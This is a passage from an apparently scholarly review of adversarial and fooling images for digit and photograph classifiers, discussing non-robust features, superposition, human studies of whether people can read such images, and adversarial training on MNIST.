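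In their *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this description and see it as support for their view. A new network can learn to classify real images from another network's mistakes only if the features behind those mistakes are useful on real images. They also discuss an experiment in which Wallace trained a network to classify MNIST digits using pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. A digit classifier's outputs for pictures of clothes can therefore contain information about how it classifies digits. For fooling images, this suggests that a network's responses to images far from its training data may be related to its responses to handwriting.

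### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the result depends on how one looks for the perturbation. He attacked one network, $f$, while requiring ten other networks, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, to keep giving the correct answer. For an image with true label $y$ and target label $t$, the search minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y),$$

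where $L$ is the penalty for not giving the stated label and $x'$ is the altered image. Any change that resembles a real feature of the target class should affect the other ten networks too, so the search avoids it.

He then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong targets on CIFAR-10, using the next class in the list as the target. The last two columns of the table show how often the new network gave an ordinary photograph its correct label and how often it gave the next label, which it would do if it had learned from the visible shapes.

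| Perturbation | Transfers to a new network | Correct label | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit on each pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on each pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on total size | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total size | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled their target network at least 98.6% of the time but hardly ever fooled another network, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing. Some perturbations therefore exploit only the quirks of one network.

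He also gave an example in which the data contain no subtle feature to exploit. The images are all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A simple linear rule separates the two classes and tolerates large changes to every pixel. After one pass through the data, a ResNet18 was also robust. With further training, it fit 99.9% of the 10,000 training images. Memorising the wrong labels made it vulnerable, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer for almost every test image.

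Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule out adversarial images that are bugs. They add that Nakkiran's images are further evidence of a link between transfer and learning, since models also failed to learn from the images that didn't transfer. Nakkiran therefore disagrees with Ilyas and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise distinguishes adversarial images that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of one set of weights.

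Both kinds of explanation may apply to the evolved digits, since just under half of the CPPN images kept their label on a second LeNet and the rest did not. To test whether the bars are shared features, one could adapt Nakkiran's method and evolve images that one LeNet confidently labels as 1 but ten other LeNets do not. If the upright bars disappeared, that would suggest they are part of what makes images transfer. If they remained, a bar alone could not be enough to make a LeNet label an image as 1, since the other ten would not have given that label to images with bars.

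### Useful for one kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that an ordinary classifier can learn from non-robust features but deny that this makes the features truly useful, because a classifier can also learn from a meaningless mark added to every picture of a class. They propose a stricter standard, under which a useful feature should help in several kinds of training.

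They made one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones. They trained four networks on each set. One was an ordinary classifier, and the other three learned without labels, by matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images. A feature's overall score is the lowest of these four ratios.

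On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust features 0.307. In earlier experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, which used only ordinary classifiers, the scores were 0.854 and 0.823. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. They also found that adversarial images transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between models given different kinds of training, even when they shared an architecture.

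The low score shows that non-robust features are less widely useful, not that they fail to predict the class. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to make it represent a very faint pattern, because getting the pattern wrong barely affects the reconstruction. The pattern could still predict the label very well. Li et al. and Ilyas et al. therefore disagree mainly about what "useful" should require.

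The transfer finding is more troubling for the evolved digits. The two LeNets that gave the same labels to many CPPN images were both trained on labelled digits, so their agreement could come from training with labels. One could check by training a network to fill in hidden parts of MNIST digits, adding a linear classifier, and testing it on the evolved images. If it also labelled the images with upright bars as 1s, the link between bars and 1s would be less likely to come from training with labels.

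### Features that share directions

Two papers from 2025 look for a cause inside the network. When a layer has to represent more features than it has units, it can assign each feature a direction in its activation space, using more directions than the space has dimensions. This is called superposition. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also partly activates others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) calls this effect interference.

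Suppose feature $j$ has strength $c_j$ and a direction $v_j$ of length 1, so that the layer's activity is $h = \sum_j c_j v_j$. A later layer that looks for feature $i$ by measuring activity along $v_i$ gets

$$v_i \cdot h = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The interference on feature $i$ is the sum of the other features' activations, each multiplied by that feature's overlap with $i$. Suppose feature $i$ is the flat base of a 2, and 50 other features each overlap with it by 0.1. If an image contains no flat base but activates each of the others at 0.2, the interference is $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1$. The later layer receives the same signal as it would from a fully active flat base.

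*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tests the relationship between superposition and robustness in three experiments, using toy models and a ResNet18. It concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

This account conflicts with that of Ilyas and colleagues, in which the altered pattern has to predict the target class in real data. With interference it doesn't have to, because the network may have learned a good feature for the flat base and still detect a base in an image that contains only unrelated marks. A new network trained on such images would learn about real digits only if the marks also predicted the digit, or if the new network arranged its features similarly.

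It is unclear how much this matters for LeNet. It has 500 units before its outputs and only ten digits to distinguish, so it may need superposition less than a photograph classifier does. But it could still represent more than 500 details of strokes and their positions. Interference would explain the evolved static better than it would explain the bars, because static can activate many features weakly at once.

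### Learning digits from perturbed noise

The evolved static has no real image underneath it, so the closest version of the relabelling experiment starts from noise. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) tried this with MNIST in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a six-layer convolutional network on real digits and used it to calculate perturbations towards chosen labels. They added these either to real digits or to random noise, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on ordinary digits. In the noise version, the new network's training data contained no handwritten digits.

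Each perturbation followed one of three limits. The first allowed changes to at most ten pixels, by any amount. The second limited the total size of the change (its L2 norm) to 2.0, which is about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly over the image. The third allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. The table gives the accuracy on real MNIST digits.

| Perturbation | On real digits, random wrong labels | On real digits, fixed wrong labels | On noise, random labels |
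|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ten pixels | 28.4% | 0.71% | 33.2% |
| Limited total size | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Limited change per pixel | 89.1% | 10.3% | 31.9% |

New networks trained on perturbed noise recognised about three in ten real digits, roughly three times as many as they would by guessing. The labels were random, so any information about digits in the training images must have come from the perturbations. This is good evidence that at least some of the patterns that make a network classify noise as a digit are also useful for recognising handwritten digits.

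The same networks got about 70% of the digits wrong, so the information may be incomplete or hard to use. One reason may be that the noise hides the perturbation. Each noise value lies between −1 and 1, so the whole noise image has a typical size of $\sqrt{784/3} \approx 16$, about eight times the limit of 2.0 on the perturbation. That can't be the only reason, since unlimited changes to ten pixels did little better. A network trained only on noise may also not learn filters that work well on clean strokes.

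Training on perturbed noise gave 26% to 30% accuracy on FashionMNIST but only about 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. Training on real CIFAR-10 photographs with added perturbations and random wrong labels gave up to 77.2%. A network's perturbations can therefore contain useful features even when training on perturbed noise fails.

The columns for real digits also show that accuracy depended on how the wrong labels were chosen. With random labels and a limit on the total size of the perturbations, the new network got 92.9% right, close to ordinary performance. With fixed labels this fell to 38.4%, because the network could also learn to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels. When the labels were fixed and only ten pixels could change, the network relied almost entirely on the shapes, so it learned to give each digit its fixed wrong label and got less than 1% right.

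### How a perturbation can contain the training digits

In a simple enough network, we can calculate what a perturbation contains. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a network with one hidden layer that separates two classes, with labels $y_k = \pm 1$. They assume that the layer is so wide that training changes each unit only slightly. With the simplest loss function, the perturbation $r$ for an image $x$ is parallel to

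$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x, x_k)\,x_k + \xi,$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the training images, $T$ is the training time and $\Phi$ is a positive weight that depends on how similar $x$ and $x_k$ are. The remainder $\xi$ becomes relatively less important as images get larger or training gets longer.

One pair in the experiments was 1s and 2s from MNIST. If the 1s have $y_k = +1$ and the 2s have $y_k = -1$, the sum adds the 1s and subtracts the 2s. With roughly equal weights, a perturbation towards 1 would brighten the pixels where 1s have more ink, including much of the upright stroke, and darken those where 2s have more, such as the two ends of the base. A perturbation towards 2 would do the reverse. Both perturbations contain information about the classes because they are largely weighted sums of the training digits.

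When a new network is trained on many different noise images with perturbations like these added, the effect of the noise averages out because the noise has no consistent relationship with the labels, while the effects of the perturbations accumulate. The same reasoning could apply to direct encoding. If LeNet behaved like one of these simple networks, the mutations that survived selection would tend to brighten and darken the same pixels as the perturbation.

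LeNet is deeper than the networks in the proof, and its layers are not especially wide. Kumano and colleagues also point out that their theory covers only low-level features, meaning the training images themselves, while attacks on deep networks probably exploit more abstract features too. So the theory explains how perturbations that people cannot read can carry class information, but not how much of LeNet's response to static comes from this.

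### Small pieces of real images

Patterns that look meaningless could also be small pieces of something readable. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes this for non-robust features. A network might respond to a small but highly predictive part of a visible feature, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and a perturbation could exploit that response without drawing the whole animal. In a 2, this part might be a short edge near the base. Static could then contain many such edges, each too small for a person to notice. LeNet's first layer would be well suited to detecting them, since each of its filters covers only 5 by 5 pixels.

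Carter and colleagues tested digit networks with small sets of pixels called sufficient input subsets, which can show whether a network accepts such pieces. Checking every combination of 784 pixels is impossible. Even a search that hides one pixel at a time, trying every remaining pixel at each step, requires $784 + 783 + \dots + 1 = 307{,}720$ evaluations for one digit. This search may miss the smallest set, because a pixel that seems unimportant early on may matter in combination with others.

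On MNIST, the convolutional network's sufficient sets for 4s mostly contained recognisable pieces of stroke. However, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) applied the idea to the photographs in CIFAR-10 and found that networks remained confident with 95% of the image masked. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so only about 51 pixels remained, and people could not see anything meaningful in them. The paper calls this overinterpretation, which means finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain no meaningful features.

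Overinterpretation differs from an adversarial perturbation because the remaining pixels come unchanged from a real photograph. The patterns also predicted the class in other images, since networks trained only on such pixel subsets reached high accuracy on test images masked in the same way. The problem therefore comes partly from the dataset, because a network can classify its images accurately by using these patterns.

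A trained network selected which pixels to keep, so the shape of the mask could help predict the label. If the network tended to keep pixels near the top for ships and near the middle for frogs, their positions would help distinguish the two classes whatever their colours. High accuracy on masked images therefore shows that pixel values and positions together predict the class, but not that the values would be enough without the network's selection.

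The patterns a network relies on depend partly on the model, not only on the data. Averaging several networks, or hiding random pixels during training, made the sufficient sets more meaningful to people.

Networks confidently classify both evolved static and the masked photographs, though people see nothing in either. The masked photographs show that unreadable patterns can be sufficient in real images, but nobody has shown this for the patterns in the static. The sufficient sets for 4s suggest that a digit network is more likely to accept readable fragments, which fits the bars better than the static.

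### From perturbed digits to evolved ones

The results for perturbed noise make it less plausible that the evolved static works only through accidents unrelated to handwriting. They do not rule out this possibility for LeNet, because Kumano and colleagues used a different network and followed its gradient instead of evolving images. The evidence about the CPPN images is even less direct, because their bars are large and visible, while most of these experiments tested changes that people can barely see or cannot interpret.

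The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues offer a cheap first test, because they apply to real digits even when the feature comes from an evolved image. One could use an evolved image $e$ for the digit 1 as a template and measure how well it matches each real digit $x$:

$$f_e(x) = \frac{e \cdot x - m}{s}.$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $e \cdot x$ over the dataset, and $y$ is $+1$ for 1s and $-1$ for all other digits. The template's usefulness is the average of $y\,f_e(x)$, with the two groups weighted equally. Comparing it with the usefulness of unevolved noise and of bars at other angles would show whether the evolved image matches real 1s unusually well. However, the test could miss features that LeNet detects in a more complicated way than by comparing an image with a template.

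A more complete test would repeat the relabelling experiment with evolved images. A new LeNet would train only on thousands of these images, each labelled with the digit it was evolved for, and then classify real MNIST digits. The CPPN images and the static would need separate tests, because a good result for one would be weak evidence about the other. As a control, other networks would train on images evolved against LeNets that had learned from randomly labelled digits. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

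If the new LeNet did much better than 10%, and better than the control, the evolved images would have to contain information that helps to classify real handwriting. That would be strong evidence against a pure off-data response, at least for the images as a group. The result would not distinguish a genuine feature from a shortcut unless the new network could also read digits written and centred under other conditions.

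A result near 10% would be harder to interpret. The evolved images might contain nothing useful, or they might be too unlike handwriting for a new network to apply what it learned from them to real digits, as may have happened with noise on CIFAR-10. The CPPN images might also be too similar to one another. If nearly every image for 1 had the same clean bar in the middle, the new LeNet might learn that shape perfectly and still misread a slanted 1.

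## Do people see what the network sees?

Nguyen and colleagues judged their evolved images unrecognisable by looking at them. A stricter test is to show the images to people who had no part in making them and ask which class each one resembles. If people can pick the class an image was evolved for, the image must contain something they also associate with that class. Most experiments of this kind use images evolved for photograph classifiers, but two used digits.

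### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answers. The main set was 48 CPPN images from the 2015 study, which AlexNet had labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. In the first experiment, 200 people saw each image with two labels, AlexNet's and one taken at random from the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and preferred it for 45 of the 48 images.

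A random alternative can be easy to rule out. People would call an orange-yellow blob a bagel sooner than a pinwheel, regardless of what AlexNet detected in it. The next experiment therefore replaced the random alternative with AlexNet's second-ranked label, which was "pretzel" for the blob. Agreement with AlexNet fell but stayed above half.

Zhou and Firestone then showed all 48 labels at once, and 88% of participants matched AlexNet more often than guessing would predict. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. The results were almost the same when another group answered the question "What is this?", so they did not depend on asking people to imagine a machine's answers.

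Directly encoded images, which look like static, were harder to match. Participants saw eight of them together, along with a label and five photographs of the class, and chose the image that fitted best. They matched each image to its label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone point out that, on close inspection, many of these images contain a small object-like patch, often near the centre. People also improved during the experiment. Practice may explain this, but all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so people could also have ruled out the ones they had already matched.

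The digit experiment used adversarial perturbations instead of fooling images. Zhou and Firestone took 100 handwritten digits that a LeNet misclassified after an attack had altered up to 14% of the pixels. Participants had to pick the network's label for each image, and could not choose the original digit. 89% of them did better than chance.

### How much agreement is 88%?

Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed these data and objected to measuring agreement by the number of people who beat chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser gets one match on average, so anyone with two matches counted as agreeing with the network, just like someone with 48. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who had exactly one match.

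To see what this measure gives when there is no agreement at all, suppose the participants are blindfolded. The probability of $k$ matches is

$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}.$$

About 36.4% of blindfolded people would get no matches, 37.2% would get one and 26.4% would get two or more. Adding half of the one-match group to the last group gives $26.4 + 18.6 = 45.0$, so by this measure 45% of blindfolded people would agree with the network.

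The measure also comes close to its maximum when agreement is still low. If everyone had a 10% chance of matching AlexNet on each image, about 98% of people would count as agreeing. A result near 90% therefore does not show whether people match the network on a tenth of the images or on all of them. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on even half of the images.

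Dujmović and colleagues prefer the average share of images on which a person and the network agree. The table shows both measures.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN images, random alternative | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN images, network's second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN images, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
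| Static, eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |

The count of people is good evidence that some agreement exists, since 88% is far above 45%, but it is a poor guide to how much agreement there is. With 48 labels, people matched AlexNet about five times as often as guessers would, but still disagreed with it on nine images in ten. For the perturbed digits, the average person matched LeNet on about 16 of the 100 images, compared with 11 for a guesser.

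Agreement between people and the network varied widely from image to image. One image evolved as a chainlink fence looked like a chainlink fence, and one evolved as a computer keyboard had rows of rectangles. But on 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. AlexNet's label was the most popular human answer for only about a quarter of the images, and it ranked ninth or tenth on average. Blind guessing would put it around the middle of the 48, so the network's label was often among the more popular answers even when it wasn't the top one.

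### Harder alternatives and other images

If people were narrowing the options by colour or outline, they should do much worse when every option has the same colour or outline. Dujmović and colleagues tested this on ten of the CPPN images, with four labels for each. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, and AlexNet labelled it "volcano". One group of participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels, and another chose between "volcano" and three competing labels, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". On average, participants agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5% of the time when they were competing. Guessing would give 25%.

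AlexNet always chooses among 1,000 classes, including all of these alternatives, and it still gave its label more than 99% confidence, which is a real difference from people. But the researchers chose the competing labels by eye to be as tempting as possible, so 28.5% is closer to a worst case than to typical agreement.

The choice of image affected people's agreement with the network as much as the choice of labels did. For each of the same ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues had people pick the most and least convincing of five evolved images, then showed these to new participants with random alternative labels. Participants' agreement with the network was well above chance for the most convincing images and significantly below chance for the least convincing, although the network was equally confident about both. People can therefore agree with the network on one image of a class and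 not on another, so a single image per class is weak evidence that people can or cannot read these images.

The success with static did not extend to new images either. The researchers generated new static images by gradient ascent from random pixels, and participants chose among three images at a time. Participants performed at chance overall, and no single image did significantly better. These images were not made by evolutionary search, so they may have lacked the central patches in Zhou and Firestone's eight images.

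A further experiment tested whether people do better with images that fool many networks. Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that visible, transferable adversarial images would tend to resemble their target class, provided the network they fool is about as accurate as a person. From 10,000 evolved images, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 that at least nine out of ten networks put in the same class. People again did well when the alternatives were random, but fell slightly below chance with competing labels, even though any two of the networks usually agreed. People also agreed with one another more than with the networks.

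That result weighs against the conjecture, but less strongly because the first author removed any images that looked like real examples of their class before settling on the 20. If transferable images do tend to resemble their class, this step would have discarded some of the clearest cases. The experiment shows that images can transfer across ten networks without being readable, but not how often this happens.

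### What people made of the evolved digits

Dujmović and colleagues used the digit images from 2015, which Zhou and Firestone did not, and theirs is the most direct human evidence on these patterns. They showed 198 people ten images of each of four kinds: CPPN and directly encoded images evolved for digits, and the same two types evolved for photograph classes. Participants always chose from ten labels, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

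People agreed with the network about 26% of the time for the photograph classes. For the digits, agreement was slightly above chance with CPPN encoding and indistinguishable from chance with direct encoding. The effect for the CPPN digits was 0.44 standard deviations, which corresponds to average agreement of roughly 14% if people's scores varied about as much as guessers' scores would.

This small effect could come from one image. Someone who always recognised the image for 1 and guessed the other nine would score 19% on average. An overall average near 14% would fit equally well with about half the participants reading the bar as a 1 or with faint hints spread over several digits. Only the results for each digit could distinguish these explanations. There was also just one randomly chosen CPPN image per digit, and the one for 1 may or may not have had a clean bar.

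For the static, people's failure is no surprise, since the digit shapes that Borji and Lin found in noise emerged only after averaging.

### Eyesight and forced choices

The two groups draw opposite conclusions from overlapping results. Zhou and Firestone infer that people and networks share at least some of the features they use to label images. Dujmović and colleagues infer that people and networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways, and that people in these experiments make educated guesses from superficial properties such as colour.

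Zhou and Firestone argue that people may fail to read some adversarial images only because the changes are too faint for the eye to see, or even for the screen to display. If so, we can learn little from the failure about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the same algorithm produced both the readable and the unreadable images, and that it would be strange if networks used invisible details only in the unreadable ones. They add that visible changes to an object's colour or pose can also fool a network.

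People and networks probably differ in how they combine the evidence in the evolved digits, not in whether they can see it. Each image has only 784 pixels, many of them strongly different from their neighbours, and a viewer can see every one at a reasonable size. A classifier can combine 80 weak contributions into an overwhelming lead, as in the earlier example, but a person looking at the same 80 dots has no obvious way to do so.

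The other argument is about forced choice. Zhou and Firestone compare fooling images to a cloud that looks like a dog. Nobody thinks the cloud is a dog, but someone who had to choose between "dog" and "teapot" would choose "dog". A network is always in this position, since it can't answer that an image only looks like a bagel. On this view, people and networks might agree about what an image resembles and differ only in the answers they can give. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's more general point, made elsewhere, that giving people and machines a task in different ways can hide what each is able to do.

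This is a fair defence of giving people a list of labels, and it applies to LeNet as much as to AlexNet. But it does not explain why people agreed with the network much less often when the list contained other plausible labels. The network's 99% confidence does not settle the matter either, because the softmax turns a moderate lead in one label's score into near-certainty, and human answers go through no such step. Comparing how people and networks rank the labels would be fairer than comparing how sure they are.

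In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) gave five participants a "cannot tell" button alongside the ten classes. He had altered small colour photographs as heavily as possible while keeping the network's original, correct label. At the two highest levels of alteration, participants named the right class in 8% or 9% of trials and pressed the button in about 80%, while the network was right every time, with nearly full confidence. These images began as real photographs, and the figures rest on only 35 judgements, but they suggest that most answers in a forced-choice test may come from people who would rather not have answered.

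Borji also made such images from MNIST digits but did not show them to people. A second network still labelled at least 94% of them correctly, and he takes this as a sign that the digits remained broadly recognisable. But two LeNets often give the same label to evolved images that people can't read, so the second network's accuracy doesn't reliably show that people could read these digits.

Participants in these studies could usually take their time, so slow, deliberate reasoning might also separate people from networks. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) examined which individual images people and networks find difficult. It traces the differences to an early stage, which makes later reflection less likely to be the main cause.

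### Can a perturbation sway a person?

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, stress the difference between guessing a network's answer and seeing the image the same way. A participant can work out why a network labelled an image "bagel" without being at all inclined to see one. Studies of perturbed photographs test the stronger claim that the patterns change what people themselves report.

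Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for about 65 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. A perturbation designed to make a set of networks answer "dog" led to more errors on cats than the same perturbation turned upside down. When the photograph showed neither animal, the perturbation still influenced which animal people chose.

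The effect doesn't depend on brief exposure. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People favoured the version that networks scored as more cat-like, though only by a few percentage points. In one experiment the other version had the same perturbation flipped left to right, so the amount of noise alone can't explain the preference. The pattern itself therefore affects people's judgement, but much less than it affects a network's, which it can reverse.

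Perturbations from networks trained to resist attacks can have much larger effects on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) gave people nine animal categories to choose from. At the largest size tested, these perturbations changed about 90% of people's answers, and perturbations aimed at a particular category produced that answer 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had hardly any effect. When the starting image was random noise, which is close to making a fooling image, people chose the intended category 70% of the time, although the images for some categories were not convincing.

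This doesn't contradict Wichmann and Geirhos, who conjecture that no tiny change could make someone see a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. They allow each colour value to change by up to 1% of its range. Gaziv and colleagues use changes that come to about 8% if spread evenly, which is enough to draw faint but visible parts of an animal.

Sometimes an attack changes an image enough that the original label no longer fits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined 2,629 small photographs on which an attack had fooled a highly robust network. Using the answers of three members of their team and the model GPT-4, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, most of the human raters chose the same incorrect label as the network. It is debatable whether the network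 is wrong to label an image a frog when people do too.

### Ambiguous digits

The largest recent study of this kind, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), looked for digit images on the border between two classes, such as images that one network classified as 3 and another as 7. It used a diffusion model, an image generator trained on handwritten digits, to keep the results close to real handwriting. After exclusions, 246 people had labelled 19,943 images, with about six answers per image.

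For close to 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one or both of the two intended digits. Digit networks can therefore influence which digits people see, as long as something else keeps the image looking like a digit. The generator probably explains part of this result, since a plausible shape between a 3 and a 7 will tend to look like one or the other whichever classifier is used.

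The networks were much worse at predicting which images people would disagree about. Before one network was trained on people's answers, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and the spread of those answers was only 0.08. Training on the answers raised it to 0.74. A network can therefore learn which handwriting is ambiguous to people, but this one had learned almost nothing about that from the correct labels of MNIST digits.

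Wei and colleagues also tuned networks to individual participants and used them to make digits that two particular people should read differently. Among the images that did split a pair, the share that split them in the predicted direction rose by about 12 percentage points. People evidently differ consistently in how they read unclear digits, so they may see different digits in the same evolved image. One person could read a bar with a faint mark at the top as a 1 and another could read it as a 7, and averaging their answers would show only weak agreement with the network.

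### What a human answer can settle

When people name the digit an image was evolved for without seeing a list of labels, they and the network are very probably using the same feature. Their agreement is weaker evidence when they choose from a list, because they could also reach the network's answer through a shortcut. For example, most people asked to label a plain green image "cow" or "submarine" would pick "cow", since cows stand on grass. Similarly, people might choose 1 for an image with very little ink, even if it has no stroke that belongs to a 1.

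A viewer's failure to recognise an image is even harder to interpret. The viewer may see the same piece of a 2 that LeNet responds to but reject the image because of everything around it, or may miss a pattern that helps predict the class. An unreadable image is therefore compatible with a shortcut, a partial feature, a useful pattern that people can't detect, or an off-data response.

A better experiment on the bars would show people many evolved images for each digit and let them type any answer, including "nothing", before asking them to choose a digit. It would also show the bars alone, copied onto a black background. If people read the copied bars as 1s but rejected the originals, and LeNet labelled both as 1 with similar logits, the surrounding marks would explain why people and the network disagreed about the originals. If people saw no 1 even in the copied bars, that would cast doubt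 on the resemblance Nguyen and colleagues noticed.

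## Do other kinds of training make the images readable?

People could read few of the digit images evolved against LeNet, but LeNet is only one kind of digit classifier. If a search produces legible digits after researchers train the classifier differently, the unreadable patterns must come from the training method, not the task. Researchers have tried training classifiers on deliberately damaged digits and making them learn what each digit looks like.

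### Training on worst-case digits

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training digits with the perturbed versions that the network currently handles worst. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

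Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The inner problem is to find the most harmful change $\delta$ that alters no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce the penalty on the altered images.

To solve the inner problem, they repeatedly raise or lower every pixel by a small fixed amount, whichever increases the penalty, and then pull back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. On MNIST they allowed changes of up to 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01, starting from a random point near the digit.

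Their network resembles LeNet but is larger. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of unaltered test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under a one-step attack. After adversarial training, it classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried.

Mądry and colleagues then found that only 3 of the 32 filters in the robust network's first layer did anything. Each of these had a single non-zero weight, so it acts on one pixel at a time instead of comparing a patch of the image with a pattern. It computes $\max(0, ax - b)$ for each pixel $x$, which is zero for every pixel darker than $b/a$. Since nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, a few thresholds like this remove many small changes and lose little of the handwriting.

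Thresholding helps a network withstand small changes in grey, but doesn't require it to learn more about what a 2 looks like. Schott and colleagues found that a network that rounds each pixel to black or white kept 64% accuracy under changes of up to 0.3, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network and 0% for an ordinary one. Thresholding probably doesn't fully explain the adversarially trained network's robustness, because when Mądry and colleagues built the features they had observed into a network by hand, an attack still fooled it on every test digit.

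### Noise that passes for a 1

Schott and colleagues tested these networks on images far from real handwriting. They started with random noise and followed the gradient to raise the probability of a chosen digit to at least 90%. Both an ordinary convolutional network and the adversarially trained one reached this level on images that people cannot recognise. The published examples are all for the digit 1.

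This is less surprising when we work out how little of the space adversarial training covers. Suppose every pixel of a training digit is pure black or pure white. A pixel of uniform random noise is within 0.3 of it 30% of the time, so the chance that a whole noise image is close enough to that digit is

$$0.3^{784} \approx 10^{-410}.$$

Even with 60,000 training digits, the chance is about $10^{-405}$. Training on altered digits therefore never reaches the region where the search begins, so it does not directly constrain the network's answers there.

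The same network was also vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels. In Schott and colleagues' tests, the median number of pixels an attack had to alter to change a digit's label was four, compared with nine for the ordinary network. The training attack could change each pixel by at most 0.3, which is too little to turn a black pixel white, so training never exposed the network to isolated white dots. SPOOF's images consist of such dots, so this kind of adversarial training may offer little protection against them.

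### Classifying an image by drawing it

Schott and colleagues proposed a classifier, called analysis by synthesis, that recognises a digit by trying to reproduce it. They trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit, using only images of that digit. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers (eight in this case), and a decoder, which turns those numbers back into an image.

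To classify an image $x$, the method ignores the encoders, because an attack could fool them like any other network. Instead, it searches each decoder $G_y$ for the eight numbers $z$ that best reproduce $x$. It tries 8,000 random settings and refines the best one with 50 gradient steps. The score for digit $y$ is

$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{\lVert G_y(z) - x \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - R(z) \right] + C.$$

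The first term penalises every pixel that the drawing gets wrong. The second, $R(z)$, penalises settings that are unusual for that digit, and $C$ is a constant. The classifier outputs the digit with the highest score.

A decoder that has learned to draw 2s from eight numbers cannot draw static, and neither can the decoders for the other nine digits, so all ten scores are very low for static. But low scores alone would not keep the confidence down, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. One of the ten drawings will be less bad than the rest, and that difference may be enough to produce a confident answer.

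Schott and colleagues therefore added a constant $\eta$ to every term:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left( e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta \right)}.$$

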